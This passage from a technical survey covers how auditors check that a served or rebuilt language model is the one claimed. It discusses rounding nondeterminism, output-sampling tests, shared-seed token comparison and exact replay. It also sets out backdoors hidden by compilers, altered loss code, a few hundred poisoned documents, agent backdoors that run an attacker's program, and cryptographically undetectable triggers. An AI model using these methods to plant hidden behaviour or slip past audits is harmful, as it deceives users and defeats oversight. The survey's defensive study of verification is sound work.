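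Small declines are still easy to miss, whether a faulty tool or a change to the prompt causes them. In April 2026, after weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality, Anthropic added an instruction to the prompt that limited the length of Claude's answers. InfoQ (2026) reports that broader tests later found a 3 percent drop for two models and that Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

### How much correct servers differ

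A test of a served model has to allow for rounding. The effect of rounding is easiest to see with greedy decoding, in which the server always picks the most likely token instead of drawing one at random. In theory, the same prompt then always produces the same answer.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested this on 12 setups, which combined two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. They gave four models the same problems on every setup. For a 7-billion-weight model that reasons at length before answering, the standard deviations across the setups were as follows:

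| Number format | Accuracy on AIME, 30 hard math problems | Accuracy on MATH500, 500 math problems | Length of AIME answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 (16 bits) | 9.15 points | 1.04 points | 9,190 tokens |
| fp16 (16 bits, more digits) | 5.74 points | 1.12 points | 5,990 tokens |
| fp32 (32 bits) | 0 points | 0.12 points | 0 tokens |

Two answers diverge where two tokens are almost equally likely. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. On another setup, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65 percent to 46.64 percent, and the rest of the answer was different. In bf16, over 90 percent of MATH500 answers diverged somewhere, compared with 2.2 percent in fp32.

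AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. When Yuan and colleagues sampled tokens at random and averaged 64 runs, the standard deviation across six setups was only 0.37 points in bf16, so the large swings don't show that some setups made the model much better at mathematics. A tester who compares one greedy run on each of two servers could still find a ten-point gap between correct copies of the same weights.

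Even a single machine can give different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes sending one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a 235-billion-weight model 1,000 times with greedy decoding. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City."

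The same model can return different results for the same request, mainly because servers process several users' requests together in a batch. When a batch is small, a kernel may split each sum among more processing units to keep them busy, which changes the order of addition. The result for one user then depends on how many other people are using the service.

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this with batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. For attention over 1,000 tokens, an ordinary kernel might use four pieces of 250 tokens when the server is quiet and fewer pieces when it is busy. The new kernel always uses three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels took 42 with the new ones.

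LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, a widely used serving program. But *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* points out that the kernels still give different bits on different GPU architectures.

### Repeating the computation exactly

A provider can also keep its ordinary kernels and record the conditions that determine the rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* lists five: the type of chip, the exact weights, how work is divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size at each step. Someone with this record can repeat the computation and expect identical bits if no kernel uses atomic addition.

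A verifier can check a provider's results without using the same chips. In tests on the main building blocks of a 4-billion-weight model, a program running on ordinary processors reproduced the results of four types of NVIDIA GPU bit for bit. The program is slow, but checking a sample is often enough. If a provider misreported 0.1 percent of its computations, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one misreported computation.

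Exact comparison can reveal different weights, a modified kernel or unreported requests in the batch, if they affect the bits. It also reveals harmless changes. Updating CUDA, NVIDIA's programming software, from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed one model's internal values by 1 to 5 percent. A verifier with no record of the update could not distinguish it from tampering.

### Testing from samples of answers

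Customers usually see only the text that a service returns. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a test they can use. The customer collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both samples could have come from the same probability distribution.

The test measures the difference between the two distributions by their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let y and y′ be two independent answers from the trusted copy to one prompt, and z and z′ two from the service. With a function k that measures how similar two answers are, the discrepancy is

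MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

where E stands for the average over all possible answers and prompts. In words, it is the average similarity within each source, added together, minus twice the average similarity between the sources. If both sources have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the result is zero.

Suppose the answers are single words, and k is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. The trusted copy outputs "yes" 80 percent of the time and "no" 20 percent, while the service outputs "yes" 70 percent of the time and "no" 30 percent. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.68, two from the service with probability 0.58, and one from each with probability 0.62. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.62 = 0.02.

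For longer answers, Gao and colleagues mainly used the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. A test then has three steps:

1. Collect several answers to each prompt from both sources and estimate the MMD.
2. Repeatedly draw both samples from the trusted copy, to find out how large the estimate can get by chance.
3. Report a difference if the estimate for the service is larger than 95 percent of those chance results.

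Counting matching positions makes the test efficient, but the test can miss differences in how words are combined. If one model answers "red apple" or "green pear" with equal probability and another answers "red pear" or "green apple" with equal probability, both use each word equally often in each position. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is therefore zero, even though the two models never give the same answer.

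Gao and colleagues tried the test on five models with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt. The changes tested included quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory, and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. The median power, or probability of detecting a real change, was 77.4 percent. The test seldom detected a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, which most users would accept.

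They then audited 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights and flagged a service only if its answers differed from both. Eleven services failed. One company's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model made by OpenAI. Each audit cost less than a dollar. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies in the audit, whose services all passed.)

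A failed test does not show what the provider changed, or that the change made answers worse. On programming problems, the MMD correlated only moderately with the difference in accuracy. In one comparison, two versions had similar accuracy because both got nearly everything wrong, but one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote gibberish.

Passing is also limited evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the test to unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, and warns that a pass covers only the prompts in the sample. Rare faults are also hard to detect. If a share ε of a service's answers comes from a faulty version, the MMD is only ε² times what it would be if every answer were faulty, so a fault in 1 percent of answers reduces it to a ten-thousandth of that value. The test is therefore much better at detecting quantization, which slightly changes every answer,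 than at detecting an intermittent fault like the one in Anthropic's compiler.

### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

Much of the variation between answers comes from the random draw of each token. A verifier can remove this variation by using the same random numbers as the provider. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test based on this idea, called Token-DiFR.

Many servers draw a token by adding a random number to each token's score and choosing the highest total. For token i, the total is

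zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the model's score, gᵢ is the random number and T is the temperature, which controls how varied the answers are. The verifier runs the provider's text through a trusted copy of the model and recalculates the totals with the same seed. If the trusted copy would have chosen token v and the provider chose token p, the difference is

δ = z_v − z_p

Suppose the verifier's totals are 7.31 for "cat," 7.29 for "dog" and 4.10 for "fish." If the provider wrote "cat," δ is 0. If it wrote "dog," δ is 0.02, which rounding could explain. If it wrote "fish," δ is 3.21, which suggests that something is wrong. The verifier caps very large values, averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from correct servers.

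In the experiments, over 98 percent of tokens from correct servers matched the verifier's exactly, which leaves little room for cheating. A looser test checks only the average probability that the trusted copy gives to the provider's tokens. Karvonen and colleagues defeated such a test by quantizing a model and adjusting its temperature until the average looked normal. Token-DiFR still detected the quantization.

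The paper also tests a variant, Activation-DiFR, which compares the model's internal values instead of its tokens. At each token, the provider compresses thousands of these values into a few numbers, using a random matrix that the verifier also has. The verifier does the same with the trusted copy and measures the distance between the two results. This variant does not need a shared seed for drawing tokens, but the provider has to modify its software and send the extra numbers.

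For Llama 3.1 8B, reliable detection took roughly the following numbers of tokens:

| Change to the service | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 300 | 2 |
| Stored attention data cut to 8 bits | 1,000 to 5,000 | 4 |
| Wrong random seed | 100 to 500 | Cannot detect |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Up to a few thousand | Cannot detect |

Activation-DiFR is more sensitive because it gets information even from tokens that match. But it checks only how the model calculates the scores, not how a token is chosen from them. A provider could write any text, run the correct model on it and send valid internal values. For the same reason, this method would have missed Anthropic's compiler fault, which affected the choice of tokens after the model had calculated the scores.

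Token-DiFR covers that stage. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a similar bug in which, for 1 percent of tokens, the server ignored the probabilities and picked at random from either the two or the 32 most likely candidates. The test detected both versions for Llama. For a larger model with noisier arithmetic, it missed the two-token version when they averaged δ, but detected it when they gave more weight to rare, large deviations. The best summary of the data depends on the fault, so a tester should use several.

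Both methods require access to the weights, so Anthropic could use them on Claude but its customers could not. Token-DiFR also requires the provider to share its seed and its method for drawing tokens. Customers of open models can avoid this second requirement by requesting greedy answers, but a dishonest provider could run the correct model only for those requests. As with every comparison, the trusted copy must not contain the same fault. If Anthropic had recalculated the choice of tokens with the faulty compiler, some of the errors could have appeared in both sets of results.

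### Why an honest rebuild would fail

All these tests treat any difference beyond rounding as a deviation. An ordinary rebuild has different weights, so with enough data it would fail even if nobody had altered a tool. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B for 42 small steps on programming examples, and their test then detected a change in the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles more than half the time. They did not test rebuilt models, but two ordinary rebuilds diverge over the whole of training, which is far longer.

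A rebuild that differs from the original could still pass if the auditor collects too few answers. With 250 short answers from each model, the test distinguished Llama-3 8B from Llama-3.1 8B only 76 percent of the time.

Activation-DiFR is even less suitable. It compares internal values position by position, and these could differ widely even if two rebuilds gave identical outputs, as in the earlier example of the two swapped neurons.

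### Using a set of honest rebuilds as the reference

An auditor could instead compare a new rebuild with several accepted ones and test whether it differs from them more than they differ from each other. Climate scientists compare a new run with an ensemble in much the same way.

Gao and colleagues' rule for two accepted versions does not extend to this case. They passed a service if it matched either the 32-bit or the 16-bit model, but an honest rebuild would not exactly match any of the others. The auditor would have to compare distances:

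1. Train n models with trusted tools, each with a different seed.
2. Measure the MMD between every pair of models, including the new rebuild.
3. Calculate each model's average distance from all the others.
4. Flag the new rebuild if its average is the largest.

If there are n accepted rebuilds and the new one was made honestly, each of the n + 1 models is equally likely to have the largest average distance, so the false-alarm rate is 1/(n + 1). Reaching the usual 5 percent requires 19 accepted rebuilds. Collecting more answers from each model would make the distances more precise but would not lower this rate. An auditor who has the weights of all the models can calculate the token probabilities directly instead of sampling answers, and the remaining noise then comes entirely from training.

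That noise can hide a change that would be obvious between two served copies. Suppose that an altered tool shifts the model's output distribution in a direction unrelated to the differences between seeds. The MMD is a squared distance, so on average

MMD(altered, honest) = MMD(honest, honest) + a²

where a is the size of the shift. For served copies with the same weights, the first term on the right is almost zero, and nearly all the measured distance comes from the alteration. For rebuilds, the first term may be much larger. If the shift is a fifth as large as the typical distance between two honest rebuilds, the MMD rises by only 4 percent.

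Even the much smaller noise from rounding can have this effect. Karvonen and colleagues combined results from several correct setups with different GPUs into one reference. With that reference, the averaged δ no longer revealed a temperature of 1.1 or the two-token bug in the model with noisier arithmetic, although it did reveal the higher temperature when provider and verifier used the same setup. The researchers left one widely used serving program out of the main reference because it differed from the others by about as much as a service that cut its stored attention data to 8 bits. An auditor deciding which rebuilds to accept would face similar choices, with larger differences between the candidates.

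A single distance between output distributions adds up differences in every direction, including those that vary a lot from seed to seed. The auditor can therefore recover some statistical power by testing for one particular change, such as a tilt toward one company's products, but this works only for changes someone has thought to look for.

An auditor who can rebuild a model bit for bit, as Open-1B's design should allow, does not need a set of models. The strict tests apply again because the weights are identical. The auditor can use the rebuild to show that the released weights came from the declared recipe, then use Token-DiFR to check whether a service is using those weights and sampling tokens from them correctly.

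## Altered compilers and training code that leave test scores unchanged

Users noticed the compiler fault at Anthropic because it spoiled answers to ordinary requests. Someone who alters a tool on purpose can limit the effect to inputs that contain a trigger, which leaves test scores unchanged. Researchers have built such backdoors at nearly every stage between the training data and the running program, and checked which tests would miss them. Changes to the data or the training code end up in the weights, but changes made after training don't, so even an exact match between two sets of weights doesn't rule them out.

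### Backdoors that appear after training

A compiler for neural networks turns a trained model into a faster program for a particular chip. It merges operations and reorders sums, so the compiled program rounds differently from the original model. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) showed that this difference can switch on a backdoor. In the paper's scenario, the attacker publishes a specially trained model, and the victim downloads it, tests it, finds nothing wrong and compiles it with an official, unmodified compiler.

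Chen and colleagues first checked how closely ordinary models match their compiled versions. Besides functional equivalence, they define decision equivalence, where both versions choose the same label for every input. Developers can check this only on a sample. In a trial of three image classifiers on 100 images each, the compiled versions chose the same label as the originals every time, but their numerical outputs differed by up to about a millionth.

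The researchers then prepared six image classifiers with 0.65 million to 21 million weights. They compiled each one with PyTorch's compiler, Apache TVM and ONNX Runtime, for an Intel processor and for an NVIDIA GPU. The trigger was a small patch in the corner of the image.

| | Before compilation | After compilation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 63.5% to 92.8%, depending on the model | The same to within 0.04 points |
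| Triggered images that get the attacker's label | 0.6% to 10.8%, close to chance | 96.6% to 100% |

On ordinary images, the two versions of each backdoored model chose the same label at least 99.91 percent of the time, compared with at least 99.94 percent for models without a backdoor. The difference between nine disagreements in 10,000 images and six would not make anyone suspicious. The attack also worked with two other compilers and with two language models that classify text.

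Four backdoor detectors (Neural Cleanse, SCAn, MM-BD and STRIP) scored the prepared models about the same as clean ones, and scored models with a conventional backdoor as more anomalous. But Chen and colleagues ran the detectors before compilation, when the trigger had no effect, so there was little to detect. A tester could also run STRIP on the compiled program, because it needs only a model's outputs. Neural Cleanse needs gradients, which compiled programs usually cannot compute.

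An attacker can also target a single toolchain. One model responded to the trigger 99.8 percent of the time when compiled for a GPU with PyTorch's compiler. With the other five combinations of compiler and hardware, the rate was 10.8 percent, about chance level. A tester using any of those five would have found nothing, even if they knew the trigger.

The one visible flaw in the prepared models was that they were 0.3 to 3 points less accurate than normally trained models of the same design. The victim has no normal model for comparison, but someone who rebuilt the model from its declared recipe would have one, and the larger gaps might well exceed the variation between seeds.

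Chen and colleagues also looked for the same weakness in 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. They compiled the models without altering them. For 31 of the models, they found a pattern of pixels that made the original and compiled versions disagree at least 80 percent of the time when the remaining pixels were filled in at random.

These patterns do not show that anyone planted a backdoor. The search started from images for which the model's top two labels were almost tied, so any rounding difference could decide the answer. The patterns were also large. In one example, the researchers could replace 25,373 pixels, about half of a standard 224 × 224 image.

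Public models provide other, weaker evidence. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) reports that a commercial scanner flagged 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models on Hugging Face. Some of these were extra branches in a model's structure that resembled backdoors, but no public analysis had yet shown that anyone could trigger them.

Different chips can have the same effect as different compilers. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) altered the weights of three image classifiers so that a chosen image got different labels on two types of NVIDIA GPU. This worked more than 94 percent of the time for nearly every pair of GPUs, and the models kept a median of 99.8 percent of their original performance. The attack is narrower than that of Chen and colleagues because it affects only images the attacker selects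 in advance, and it became unreliable with more than four images.

The attack failed completely for one pair, an ordinary A100 GPU and a virtualized one running a ResNet classifier, because the two gave identical bits. Both attacks depend on rounding differences that testers normally accept as harmless. Fixed arithmetic of the kind used for Open-1B would make audits easier, and it would also prevent both attacks if it made the original and compiled versions give the same bits on every chip.

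Fixed arithmetic would not stop an attacker who controls the compiler. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) modified the TVM compiler to add a small trigger detector to the models it compiled. If the detector finds the trigger, the program gives the attacker's chosen answer; otherwise, the output is unchanged. In tests on images and text, the trigger always worked and accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall. Searching the training data or the weights would not reveal the backdoor, because it is in neither.

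The compiled program contains the added code. Clifford and colleagues examined an altered copy of the language model BERT with Ghidra, a tool that turns machine code back into readable code. The program's top-level structure had not changed, but one function of about 12,000 lines had grown by about 600, in a program of tens of thousands of lines. They concluded that an inspector who knew exactly what to look for could find the addition, but that in general the search would be hopeless.

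### Altered training code

In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020), Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov altered the training code that computes the loss. The attacker in their scenario contributes this code to a shared software library and never sees the training data, the run or the finished model. During training, the altered code creates examples containing a trigger and rewards the model for answering them as the attacker wants.

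| Task | Accuracy with clean code | Accuracy with altered code | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing objects, trained from scratch | 65.3% | 65.3% | 99% |
| Recognizing objects, fine-tuned, one-pixel trigger | 69.1% | 68.9% | 99% |
| Judging whether film reviews are positive | 91.4% | 91.3% | 98% |
| Counting faces in a photograph | 87.3% | 86.9% | 62% |

The trigger in the film reviews was the name of the director Ed Wood. A few reviews in the test set already contained this name without the tester noticing, but they were too few to change the total score. The model for counting faces secretly identified particular people when one pixel was off. Its success rate was lower, at 62 percent, because identifying people is much harder than attaching a fixed label.

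The usual software tests would not have caught the change. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that loss tests in the three most popular PyTorch-based code collections of the time checked only the shape of the result, not its value. They also adapted the altered code to evade three kinds of defense, including Neural Cleanse. This lowered accuracy by up to 0.9 points, so evading a detector can make the change easier to see in the scores.

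The altered code also uses more time and memory, because it runs extra examples through the model. The researchers reduced this overhead by attacking only a tenth of the batches. They point out that few users know how long training should take on their own hardware. An auditor could find out by repeating the run with clean code on the same machines, and could treat unexplained extra time as a warning.

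### A few hundred poisoned documents

An attacker may not need access to any software if the developer collects training text from the public web. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of this text, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage.

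Researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and twice as much. They trained each setup with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each number, which made 72 models in total. The poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

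The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity after the trigger. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably damaged text, and successful attacks produced rises above 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest's.

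Smaller experiments gave similar results for other behaviors. Souly and colleagues continued training a 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. In the Llama experiment, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

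The figure of 250 documents applies to one simple behavior in models of up to 13 billion weights. The pretraining experiments did not establish whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, or whether more complex behavior needs more documents. In the Pythia experiment, at least 1,700 further training steps on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, and how much it weakened depended on how the researchers had mixed the poisoned documents into the training data.

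In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of which were poisoned. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. The backdoor made the agents download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

The backdoor survived, and the largest model issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 percent of requests that mentioned a file path containing a certain company's name. With an artificial trigger made of rare characters, the figure was 10.5 percent. The poisoned models averaged 58.5 percent on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean model.

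The poisoned 0.1 percent of the text contained about 100 million tokens, over 200 times as many as the 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 0.0005 percent, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount Souly and colleagues used. The largest model still issued the command some of the time. This result does not show that the amount of poisoned text needed for such behavior stays constant as the training text grows, because Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text.

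### The odds of meeting a trigger

Suppose that a share p of all inputs shows the hidden behavior, and that a tester tries n inputs at random. The chance of meeting it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, as in the random audits of Open-1B's training steps. For a 95 percent chance, the tester needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If an alteration affects one input in a million, a tester needs to try about three million random inputs to have a 95 percent chance of finding an affected one. A typical test set of 10,000 examples has a 1 percent chance of including one. A tester who tries 10,000 random inputs and sees nothing wrong can conclude, with 95 percent confidence, only that fewer than about three in 10,000 inputs are affected.

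The triggers in *ImpNet* are rarer. The text trigger is a pattern in the spacing of a common word, with 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, possible variants. Clifford and colleagues searched Wikipedia for the one they used and found no match. A tester who knew the general form and tried variants at random would need about 14 million attempts for a 95 percent chance of finding it. The image trigger has 2³⁰⁰ possible variants, so the same chance would require about 6 × 10⁹⁰ attempts.

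The formula assumes that the tester would recognize the hidden behavior. A tester could look for labels that differ between a model and its compiled version, but up to six in 10,000 differ for harmless reasons. Three million tests could therefore produce up to 1,800 harmless disagreements and, on average, three caused by the trigger. Harmless disagreements are far more common between two honest rebuilds. The ResNet-50 models with different seeds disagreed on 16 percent of images, and at that rate three million tests would produce 480,000 disagreements.

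The trigger may also work only some of the time. With the rare characters, Hu and colleagues' agent usually did not respond to the trigger even over 32 attempts. If the trigger appears in one input in a million and works one time in ten, the tester needs about 30 million tests.

More importantly, p depends on where the inputs come from. File paths with a company's name are common on that company's computers but may never occur in a public benchmark. If they never do, p is zero for a tester who uses only the benchmark, and no number of tests is enough.

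The same arithmetic applies to reading training data. If someone had hidden 250 poisoned documents among the 332 million that Gensyn published for Open-1B, a reader would have to check about four million random documents for a 95 percent chance of finding one. Gibberish would be easy to recognize, but many of the poisoned documents that Hu and colleagues used looked like ordinary technical notes.

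### Which comparisons would react

The table shows what an auditor would see after rebuilding the model with clean tools, if honest runs match bit for bit and no test input contains the trigger.

| Change | Weights | Loss curve | Scores and output distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model prepared for an official compiler | Mismatch | Mismatch only if the attacker publishes the real curve | Perhaps slightly different |
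| Compiler that adds a trigger detector | Match | Match | Match |
| Altered loss code | Mismatch | May shift | Nearly the same |
| Poisoned documents in the declared data | Match | Match | Match |
| Poisoned documents secretly added to the original run | Mismatch | Probably no visible change | Nearly the same |

Exact comparison of weights detects three of the five changes, but only if runs without tampering match bit for bit. It misses the altered compiler, which doesn't affect the weights, and poisoned documents in the declared data, because the rebuild trains on them too.

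A normal-looking loss curve is weak evidence that the loss code hasn't been altered. If it has been, the loss that the training program normally logs comes from the altered code and combines the loss on the real task with the loss on the attacker's examples. A visible jump when the attack begins would still be suspicious.

An audit's chance of finding secretly added documents depends on how many training steps they affect. The 250 documents would fill less than a tenth of one Open-1B step, but scattered at random they would affect about 250 steps. As in the earlier example of 250 altered steps, an audit of 1,000 random steps would probably find one. An attacker could put all the documents in one step, but that might weaken the attack. Souly and colleagues found that models had to see more poisoned examples when each batch contained many of them.

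A replay that compares weights within a tolerance would be much less useful, because the smallest addition that Choi and colleagues detected contained 60 times as much text as the 250 documents.

### Defenses

To detect changes made after training, a user can compare the compiled program's outputs with those of the original model, or of a version built by an independent compiler, while the system is in use. The user doesn't have to guess the trigger, because the comparison covers the inputs the attacker sends. The original model is the safer reference. Chen and colleagues found one backdoor that worked with all three compilers on both kinds of hardware, so comparing compiled versions with each other would have missed it.

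Running everything twice doubles the computation, and the user has to decide how to handle the few harmless disagreements. The method also misses backdoors that are already active in the weights, such as those from altered loss code or poisoned data, because every correct compiler preserves them.

Clifford and colleagues suggest a similar check that needs only one compiler. The user runs each input twice, once with a little random noise added, and looks for completely different answers, since the noise will usually destroy the trigger. They warn that an attacker could design a trigger that survives noise. They advise against compiling each layer with a different compiler, because every additional compiler is another possible target and an altered compiler for the first layer alone could still do serious damage.

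Fine-tuning on clean data disrupts backdoors that depend on rounding. A single step reduced the success rate of the hardware-triggered attack to 6 percent or less. Fine-tuning helped less against the compiler-triggered attack. One fine-tuned classifier still gave 24 percent of triggered images the attacker's label, compared with 10 percent for a clean model. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so the model no longer matches the one an auditor checked. It does not stop a compiler from adding the backdoor afterwards.

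To protect the loss computation, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose that an expert review and sign the full chain of operations in a training step. The training program then compares every step with the signed version, because an attack can succeed by altering only some steps. This works if the attacker can change only the loss code and not the check.

Reviewers can also find an alteration by reading the source code, but in a study cited by Childress and colleagues, only 37 percent of professional reviewers noticed a malicious addition to a model's structure. Automated formal verification covers only some of a compiler's operations and checks for logical errors, whereas the attack by Chen and colleagues needs no error beyond normal rounding.

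Clifford and colleagues conclude that users need a verifiable record of every stage, including compilation. An auditor who has matched the weights could compile them again with a trusted copy of the same compiler and compare the result with the original program bit for bit. This would expose a compiler like the one in *ImpNet* if compilation is deterministic and the trusted copy does not contain the same alteration, as it could after an attack like Thompson's.

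## Backdoors proved undetectable

The attacks described so far escaped the tests that researchers tried, but a better test might have found them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors escape every test that runs in a reasonable time. The proof, like modern cryptography, assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in practice.

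The paper's example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for judging loan applications. The company adds a backdoor that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by slightly changing the application, for instance in the last digits of the loan amount. It can then sell these changes to applicants. The bank can easily measure the model's accuracy on ordinary applications, but no practical amount of further testing would reveal the backdoor.

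### What "undetectable" means

Suppose a tester receives a model that is either honest or backdoored, and runs a program A that flags models it judges to be backdoored. Honest and backdoored models are computationally indistinguishable if, for every efficient program A, the difference

P(A flags a backdoored model) − P(A flags an honest model)

is negligible. Both conditions refer to a security parameter n, roughly the length of the attacker's secret key. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A difference is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² and every other fraction of this form.

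The first probability is the test's power and the second is its false-alarm rate, so an undetectable backdoor makes the two practically equal. A test that rejects 5 percent of honest models will also reject about 5 percent of backdoored ones, which is no better than rejecting models at random. Comparing the model with many honest rebuilds doesn't help, because A may already train as many of them as its computing limits allow.

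The definition has two main versions. In the black-box version, the tester can only send inputs to the model and observe the outputs. In the white-box version, the tester also sees the weights and the training data. White-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee because a tester with the weights can still run every black-box test, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out.

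### A trigger that nobody can forge

The black-box construction works for any model and uses digital signatures. A signer has a private key, which produces a signature for any message, and publishes a second key, which anyone can use to check signatures. Without the private key, producing a valid signature is practically impossible. The dishonest trainer builds a signature checker into the model:

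1. The model treats every input as three parts: some content w, a single bit y and a string of bits σ.
2. It checks whether σ is a valid signature for w and y.
3. If so, it gives the answer that y specifies. Otherwise, it gives the honest model's answer.

To control the answer on an input, the trainer sets y, signs w and y with the private key, and writes the signature into an unimportant part of the input. A 512-bit signature would fit in the lowest bits of 512 pixels, about 1 percent of the pixels in a 224 × 224 image.

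The proof is that any input on which the honest and backdoored models disagree must contain a valid signature, so a tester who found one would have forged a signature. An efficient test that could do this would break the signature scheme. Secure signature schemes exist if one-way functions do. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and cryptographers widely believe they exist, but nobody has proved it.

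Signatures also protect the trigger from people who can read the model. An inspector who found the code that *ImpNet* adds could work out its trigger, but a model with a signature-based backdoor contains only the public key, which can check signatures but not create them. Even someone who collected many triggered inputs could not use them to activate the backdoor on a new input.

However, the proof does not rule out someone noticing the signature checker by reading the weights. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a version for image classifiers and reports that the checker adds considerable overhead.

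### What matching results can exclude

A matching loss curve cannot rule out this backdoor, because the trainer can add the checker after an honest training run and still publish the genuine curve from that run.

Matching test scores cannot rule out a backdoor either, however long the test. Goldwasser and colleagues first describe a simpler version that uses n yes-or-no checks instead of a signature. A random input passes all n checks with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With 128 checks, the chance that a billion billion random inputs include one that activates the backdoor is about 3 × 10⁻²¹. In the signature version, choosing inputs cleverly does not help find one.

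The same is true of comparing single answers or whole output distributions. Suppose an auditor rebuilds the honest model perfectly and compares it with the backdoored one. The two are not functionally equivalent, because an input with a valid signature can make the backdoored model give a different answer. But they are behaviorally equivalent on every input that anyone without the private key can find. The theorem covers only the model's outputs, so a tester could still notice the checker by other means, such as timing the model.

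### When the tester has the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues proved white-box undetectability only for two kinds of small network. Both have a single hidden layer whose weights the trainer draws at random and never changes, so training adjusts only the output weights.

The first kind uses a method called random Fourier features. For an input x, the network computes

f(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

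where the gᵢ are lists of random numbers, the bᵢ are random shifts and the wᵢ are the trained weights. The attacker chooses a secret list s and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · s is very close to 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 or another half-integer. Adding s to the input then moves every cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses its sign. For example, if gᵢ · x + bᵢ is 0.1, the cosine is 0.81. If gᵢ · s is 2.5, the sum becomes 2.6 and the cosine becomes −0.81. Every term changes sign, and so does the answer.

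Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient test for telling these lists from ordinary random ones could also be used to solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. They assume these problems are hard even for quantum computers. The second kind of network uses ReLU neurons, and its proof assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern affecting only a few coordinates of random data.

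In both cases the attacker can train the output weights honestly on the declared data. The attacker cheats only in choosing the random numbers, and the tester may see all of them.

The cosine backdoor is undetectable, but two weaknesses mean that it gives its owner no special power. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to obtain s and then use the backdoor too. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also point out that an attacker without the key can find even stronger misleading inputs for these networks.

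### Backdoors that unlimited computing cannot reveal

Bogdanov and colleagues address that weakness and extend white-box undetectability to networks with many layers. Their backdoor is also statistically undetectable, so even testers with unlimited computing power could not detect it.

The first layer of their network multiplies the input by a matrix A, which turns n input numbers into a much smaller number m. The attacker picks a random list z of n entries, each +1 or −1, and then draws A at random subject to the condition that Az is almost zero. For any input x,

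A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

The later layers therefore receive almost the same numbers for x and x + z, and the outputs are almost the same too.

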